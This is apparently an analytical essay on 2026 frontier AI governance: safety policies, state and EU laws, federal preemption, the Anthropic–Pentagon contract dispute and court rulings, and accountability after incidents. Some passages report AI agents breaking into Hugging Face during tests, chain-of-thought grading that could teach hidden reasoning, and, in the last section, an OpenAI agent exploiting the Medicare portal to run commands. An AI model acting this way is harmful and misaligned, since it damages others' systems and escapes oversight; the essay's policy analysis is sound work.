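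### Missing, broken and changed rules

Better records would also help explain why a guardrail failed, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Much of what went wrong in the 2026 tests came from missing rules, so fining the companies for breaking the rules they had would not have helped much. OpenAI did not require monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

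OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Anthropic asks outside testers to take several precautions, including confirming that every exercise is solvable. OpenAI's findings support that request, because 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board were ones none of its models had ever solved.

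Finding broken rules requires checking whether they are being applied. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. OpenAI made a similar mistake, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

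These look like accidents, so an automatic check that stops a run when a safeguard is off might do more good than a fine. Penalties are better suited to promises that a company neglects on purpose. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received close to that share.

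Changed rules are harder to deal with, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current policy will find nothing wrong. Anthropic could pass such an audit even if it trained a model today that its old policy would have stopped. Companies need to revise their rules as they learn more, and one that could never relax a bad rule would probably write vaguer ones. A sensible compromise would let a company tighten its policy at once but require it to publish any loosening, with reasons, perhaps 90 days in advance. Models already in training would stay under the old version. The company could still loosen its policy after the notice period unless someone else had the authority to refuse.

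## Which laws bind developers now, and whether federal law should displace them

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety policy to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official can block the change, but the company must follow whichever version is in force. METR describes the commitments in these policies as legally binding, since California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Some of the voluntary promises companies made in 2023 are therefore now legal requirements for the largest developers.

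New York and Illinois have copied much of California's text, and the European Union has a broader law of its own. The main rules for developers are these:

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; a report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
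| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; the emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
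| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data; under the Code, safety summaries where needed | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than half an hour's revenue, while a penalty of 3% of revenue is $600 million.

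### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Later training counts too, so a model built with 9 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the threshold if the company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

Computing power and revenue are much easier to check than dangerous capabilities, and a company can usually tell before training whether the law will apply. But both are only loosely related to danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would escape most of the duties, and better training methods may produce equally capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027.

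Smaller companies above the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. But the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that did not comply.

The companies also write the frameworks themselves. California requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds, protects its weights and manages the risks of internal use, but doesn't specify how strict these measures must be. The possibility of a penalty for breaking a promise gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer. A company that promises to pause training in a certain situation can be penalized for continuing, whereas one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is probably safe.

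New York started with a tougher bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the changes brought the law closer to California's and may make it easier to comply with both.

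One surviving difference is a filing requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid costs. However, New York's office can write rules that require more reporting without a new statute.

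Illinois went further than the others by making audits compulsory. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material and must report on the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the rules. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

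This is much firmer than the Accord. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The audit also depends largely on the developer's own framework, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. In the version the Illinois Senate approved, even state officials are entitled only to a redacted report.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't oblige any developer to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to a matter they were responsible for at the client within the previous 12 months. They can also apply for a state credential as an "independent verification organisation".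 On 18 September, Newsom signed an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier companies.

So Illinois will require audits but have no register of auditors, while California will have a register but leave audits voluntary. A reasonable system would include both a register and compulsory audits, and a large developer that operates in both states could end up subject to something close to that.

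### One event, several definitions

The state laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident", which they define narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen weights or a loss of control, but only if somebody is killed or injured. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

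California's law on AI safety incidents can plausibly be read to exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which would be strange because it was the most serious AI break-in of the year. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the attack in California only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes, and lawyers could argue about that at length.

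Stolen weights show how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model and nobody is hurt:

| Rule | Is this an incident? |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: what a company must report | No, unless it leads to injury or catastrophe |
| California: which employees have whistleblower protection | Yes, if the theft damages property or causes its loss |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious; the company reports within 5 days |
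| FRONTIER Act, still before Congress | Yes |

California's SB 53 defines the term in two different ways. The definition in its employment provisions includes damage to property and helps determine whose job qualifies for special protection. An employee could therefore be protected because she guards against a kind of theft that her employer need not report to the state. The federal bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, avoids this problem by counting any unauthorised access to the weights.

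The deadlines also start at different moments. In New York and Illinois, a company must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. In California, it has 15 days from discovering the incident. If engineers had good grounds for suspicion on 1 March and confirmed the incident on 8 March, the reports to New York and Illinois would be due on 4 March, but California's might not be due until 23 March. National Law Review reports that leading House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to notify Congress within 48 hours of detecting an incident, but the request is not legally binding.

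These differences are irritating but manageable, because a company can write one report that meets the shortest deadline and send it to everyone. The narrow definition of an incident is a bigger problem, because a company may not have to report anything until somebody has been hurt.

### What Europe can now enforce

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of all general-purpose models, including less powerful ones, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

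The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission and delivered in July 2025. The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Developers that sign also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

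These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now ask a developer for documents and information, and fine it for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer isn't enough, or if independent scientists have warned of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces the fine of up to 3% of turnover, and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

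Of the powers now in force, the power to restrict a model comes closest to a published, reviewable power to stop one. Unlike Anthropic in June, a European developer, or an American one selling in Europe, can read the grounds for action in advance and argue its case before a decision is made and again in court.

The Commission's power also has limits. It covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep using it everywhere else. The process is also likely to be slow if the company resists, whereas the Commerce Department acted within days. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The break-ins of 2026 began during testing, and it is less clear how far the Act applies to models at that stage.

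Outsiders may find early enforcement hard to follow, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests for information. The best evidence that the system works would be a decision that restricts a dangerous model and is upheld in court, but that will take years.

### How federal law could displace the state laws

Congress can preempt, or displace, state rules on a subject by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that it has done so by implication, if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for the states.

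A federal law can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. Most of the argument over federal AI law is about which kind Congress should choose.

A president can't normally preempt a state statute by executive order, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. New York still enacted the RAISE Act eight days later.

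The order also asked for a proposal for federal legislation, which the White House published in March 2026. This framework said that states should not regulate the development of AI models, because development is an interstate matter with consequences for national security. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, their control over where companies build data centres, and the right to set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all regulate how companies develop models, so a federal statute based on the framework would probably displace them. The framework proposed no comparable duties to replace them.

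The Justice Department's main court case concerned a Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the department joined the case that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The episode suggests that a federal lawsuit can help push a state to narrow a law, but it is weak evidence that states would do the same with frontier safety laws, which contain no exemption for diversity efforts.

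### One national rule or a floor

Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest state tends to set the rule for everyone. About one American in nine lives in California, and people in the other states had no vote on SB 53, California's AI law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Opponents of SB 53 therefore can't count on judges to strike it down merely because it affects business elsewhere, so they have good reason to ask Congress to override it.

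Expertise is another argument for federal control. In these states, incident reports go to two emergency agencies, an attorney general and a financial regulator, none of which has the intelligence services' knowledge of foreign attackers. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said that only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants, though it let California block new plants for economic reasons. But by then Congress had created a regulator that could shut down a reactor, and no federal safety law yet gives anyone the equivalent power over AI.

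Tam contrasts the concrete obligations in state laws with federal proposals that have yet to become law. The strongest argument for keeping the state laws is that if Congress displaced them before replacing them, American developers would have fewer legal duties than they have today, and guardrails would depend more on the Accord's promises.

The three laws also don't conflict much. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a national standard in practice. The second description fits the texts better, because the laws' definitions are often identical word for word and none forbids what another requires. A developer can comply with all three by publishing one framework,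 reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor for Illinois.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws is more reasonable as a prediction than as a description of current law. Three similar laws are easy to follow, but thirty might not be, and New York's office can already add requirements that California lacks. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting. California and Illinois clearly see the appeal of uniform rules, since both forbid their cities to regulate frontier developers separately.

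California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least about as strict. Illinois accepts an equivalent federal regime in place of its whole act, but only if that regime requires independent audits. Congress could use the same test for preemption, with a federal duty displacing a state one once it was in force and at least as demanding. Developers would then have one set of rules, and there would be no period when neither duty applied.

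State politicians generally aren't asking to be the only ones regulating AI. When Newsom signed the two auditing laws, he called for "robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. These statements are partly political, since both men have reason to make the state look important, but their position is compatible with a national law that is at least as strong as California's.

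### What the election changed

Congress failed to preempt state AI laws even under Republican control. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. The Democratic victories of November 2026 make another attempt much less likely to succeed. National Law Review says that Democrats' proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, and advises companies not to pause work on complying with state laws in the hope that Congress will override them.

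Democrats can now block a bill that would bar stricter state laws before it reaches President Trump, and he can still veto one that would set only a federal minimum. If neither side gives way, the state laws remain. The administration can go on suing states and putting conditions on federal money until January 2029, so developers can't be certain that every provision will last. They still have to prepare for New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

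These laws do much less to control how the federal government uses AI. All three exclude its lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so an agency may be able to avoid one of California's requirements through the terms of its contract for a model.

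## Who may lift a safeguard when the customer is the military

The year's largest dispute over military AI was also about a contract clause. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Two federal courts have since reviewed versions of that finding and reached different conclusions.

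### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

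Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Nobody at the department treated those exclusions as a security risk at the time.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services, so any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to his order.

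Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, exchanged drafts by email for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defence orders. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act implied that it was essential.

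Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The following morning, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft that they were "very close here".

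### The case for the department

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Officers answer to the defence secretary and the president, whom Congress can question and voters can replace, but neither Congress nor voters can replace Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation therefore shares in decisions about war without having to answer for them. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another executive used the same power to forbid the military to use a model in defence of an ally he disliked.

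The department also worried that Anthropic's limits could disrupt an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it, but a commander could still wonder whether the company would object to a later operation.

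Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The military can buy elsewhere if a supplier withdraws, but it can't be sure how it may use a product if the supplier stays and keeps a say.

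The department says it has no plans for either use. WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. This makes the dispute mainly about who decides, and it weakens any claim that the two limits would have blocked something the department needed. The limits could still have caused trouble in borderline cases. For example, a system that shoots down incoming drones after an officer switches it on might count as fully autonomous, and the officer would not want to settle that question with a supplier's lawyers.

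### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. A developer is well placed to know this because it has seen how its models fail. Claude's break-ins during testing later gave the argument some support, because a weapon that misjudged its situation as badly as Claude did could kill people.

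Anthropic objected to surveillance on different grounds, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Unintended collection might become less of a problem as models improve, but surveillance that the law doesn't address would become more of one. Much of the surveillance argument therefore supports a lasting limit, whereas the reliability argument supports one that both sides could revisit after better tests.

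Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining terms, as any seller may. This is a good answer to the charge of holding the military hostage, but a weaker one on the real-time exceptions, because a company that grants or refuses them during an operation is taking part in a military decision.

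The two sides agree on more of the law than their public quarrel suggests. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic agreed. If Hegseth had simply let the contract lapse, a court would have had little to review. The lawsuits are about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its demands.

### What other developers accepted

At least one other supplier, OpenAI, seems to have shared these concerns, although Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised them. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the break with Anthropic, and later published some of the wording. The agreement permits all lawful purposes, but the department may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters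 and involves staff with security clearances. After public criticism, it announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

Amodei told his staff that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival's contract, but the clause on weapons does largely repeat rules the department already has to follow. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for senior officials to approve certain systems. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, so the limit should remain even if the department later relaxes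 those rules. That is a useful promise, but a narrower one than Anthropic wanted.

xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February, according to press reports. Google followed in April. The Information reported that its agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A clause like that states an intention, and the company would have trouble enforcing it. None of these contracts is public in full, so outsiders cannot tell what a supplier could do if it believed the department had broken one.

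### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. In San Francisco, before Judge Lin, it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The second suit challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that act, a company has 60 days to file a challenge, which goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Neither case concerns the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June.

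The early rulings differed. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

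Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering hidden attacks, such as a supplier planting hostile code, and found that a company openly refusing a contract term was not doing anything of that kind. The department's only explanation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

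She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 act refers to the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that the last phrase also implied malice because it ends a list of hostile acts. The majority disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)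 notes that the majority distinguished Lin's ruling by pointing to the different wording.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | A person, whether or not hostile |
| Is malice necessary? | In effect, yes; the law targets covert sabotage | No; the ability to "manipulate" the product can be enough |
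| Evidence of risk | No articulable basis to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest were enough, given the urgency |
| Present effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and contract work |

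The split stems partly from the wording of the statutes and partly from the judges' opposite conclusions on a factual question, why Hegseth acted. His ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority, since it tied the designation directly to the contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin, as does her finding that the record contains no mention of supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. The contract dispute and Anthropic's public statements probably both motivated him. Lin held that the government had to show it would have done the same without those statements, which is hard to believe of the broadest orders because the department continued its talks with the company. The majority was reviewing a narrower action, which the contract dispute more plausibly explains.

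The judges also disagreed about urgency. The majority pointed out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Lin saw no emergency, because the department itself decides when to install a new Claude model.

### A clause in a contract and a refusal in the model

The two courts' descriptions of Anthropic's power over Claude also seem to conflict. Lin wrote that the company's military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

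Suppose an air defence unit uses Claude to help identify and engage incoming drones, and its commander wants to let the system fire by itself. If the contract is the only safeguard against this, the commander can order it anyway. Anthropic cannot see the order or switch the model off, and can argue breach of contract only afterwards. If Anthropic has trained the model to refuse, the commander may not find out until the drones are overhead, and no officer can override its training. The majority feared that a defence system might "fail to engage" for this reason. Military Times quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations.

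On the facts in Lin's order, Claude Gov's safeguards work as follows:

| Safeguard | What it does when a user crosses a limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing at the time; Anthropic may have a claim for breach | Anthropic, by agreeing to a change |
| Trained behaviour | The model may refuse | Anthropic, by training a replacement that the department then tests and installs |
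| Monitor | Records a risk score that Anthropic cannot see; cannot block anything | It restricts nothing, so no one needs to |

The two judges' statements can be partly reconciled by distinguishing installed models from future ones. Anthropic cannot change a Claude model once the department has installed it, and the government dropped its earlier claim to the contrary. But Anthropic decides how to train the next model. The majority treated that influence as enough and cited occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. In the California case, the government relied on a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained limits can stop legitimate work, but if it was among the refusals the majority had in mind, it is poor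 evidence about Claude Gov.

The majority's worry about trained refusals is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, because all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At oral argument, Rao herself called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's agreement lets it run its own filters on military requests, and these could also block a request at a bad moment.

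Signing the clause would not have removed the danger either, because a model trained to refuse a task will keep refusing it whatever the contract permits. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. Testing is the better protection, and the department already tries each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real operations before approving it. These tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions, but they address the risk more directly than a promise about lawful uses does.

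This makes the fear of trained refusals a good reason for the department to buy a different model, but a weaker reason for a designation that also restricts what other companies may use in defence work. The department told Lin that it could not have used its ordinary purchasing powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules appeared to cover it.

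Henderson thought the majority's reading gave the government far too much power, because a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. She believed Congress wrote the 2018 act to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is different. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk. The comparison is a little unfair, because such a company isn't manipulating a product. But if a manipulation can be forbidden even without malice, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary design choice.

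### The request for a rehearing

Under the two rulings, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to. Lin's ruling still protects those contractors' non-military business with Anthropic.

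On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief in its support. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth announced his decision first and had officials supply the reasons afterwards. They also feared that developers would stop building safeguards if any limit the department disliked could lead to a designation. Hegseth's post came four days before his formal determination, which supports the first point. The second is a prediction, and OpenAI's contract suggests that developers can still negotiate some limits if they do it quietly.

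On the other side, Foretek (2026) describes a brief from a Trump-aligned think tank that drew on Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. The statements show that the company considers the technology dangerous, but not that it would sabotage a customer. A department worried by them would also have to worry about OpenAI.

The government filed its response on 18 November and, Foretek reports, told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That is difficult to accept, because the ruling interprets a statute that applies to technology suppliers across the federal government.

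Full appeals courts rarely rehear a case, and a majority of the active judges must order it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings also improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when he wrote. If it fails, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

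### Where the law is silent

Even a final victory for one side would not settle what the military may do with AI. Lin decided that the government may not punish a supplier for its views, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the secretary may exclude a supplier whose restrictions he reasonably considers a risk. Neither court ruled on whether an autonomous weapon or a particular form of surveillance would be lawful. They also did not decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model without its safeguards, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

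"All lawful uses" therefore restricts the military no more than the law does. For autonomous weapons, the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, but no federal statute generally requires a person to approve each strike. The main American rule is the department's own directive, which the department can rewrite.

Surveillance law has a similar gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government normally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from a telephone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data bought from commercial brokers. A few analysts could search only a small part of such data, but a model could combine it with social media posts and public records to profile millions of people, perhaps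 without breaking any law. Parnell says that mass surveillance is illegal, but he may not count this as mass surveillance.

When the law permits something that many people would find alarming, any limit currently comes from department policy or from terms a supplier has negotiated. Voters have some control over department policy but little over a supplier's terms, which last only until the department finds a more accommodating supplier. Congress could set the limits itself in the annual defence bill by requiring human approval for defined kinds of attack and a warrant for searches of purchased data about Americans. Commanders would then be following rules made by elected officials, as the department says it wants, and Anthropic would have less reason to put the same rules in a contract.

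## Who answers when a guardrail fails

Even if Congress wrote those limits, an AI system could still cross one. Four questions of accountability then arise: whom the company must tell, who investigates, who pays for the damage, and whom a court can punish. The law may be clear on one of these and unclear on the others. An intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test case because the damage was small and the government has released an unusually full record.

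### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

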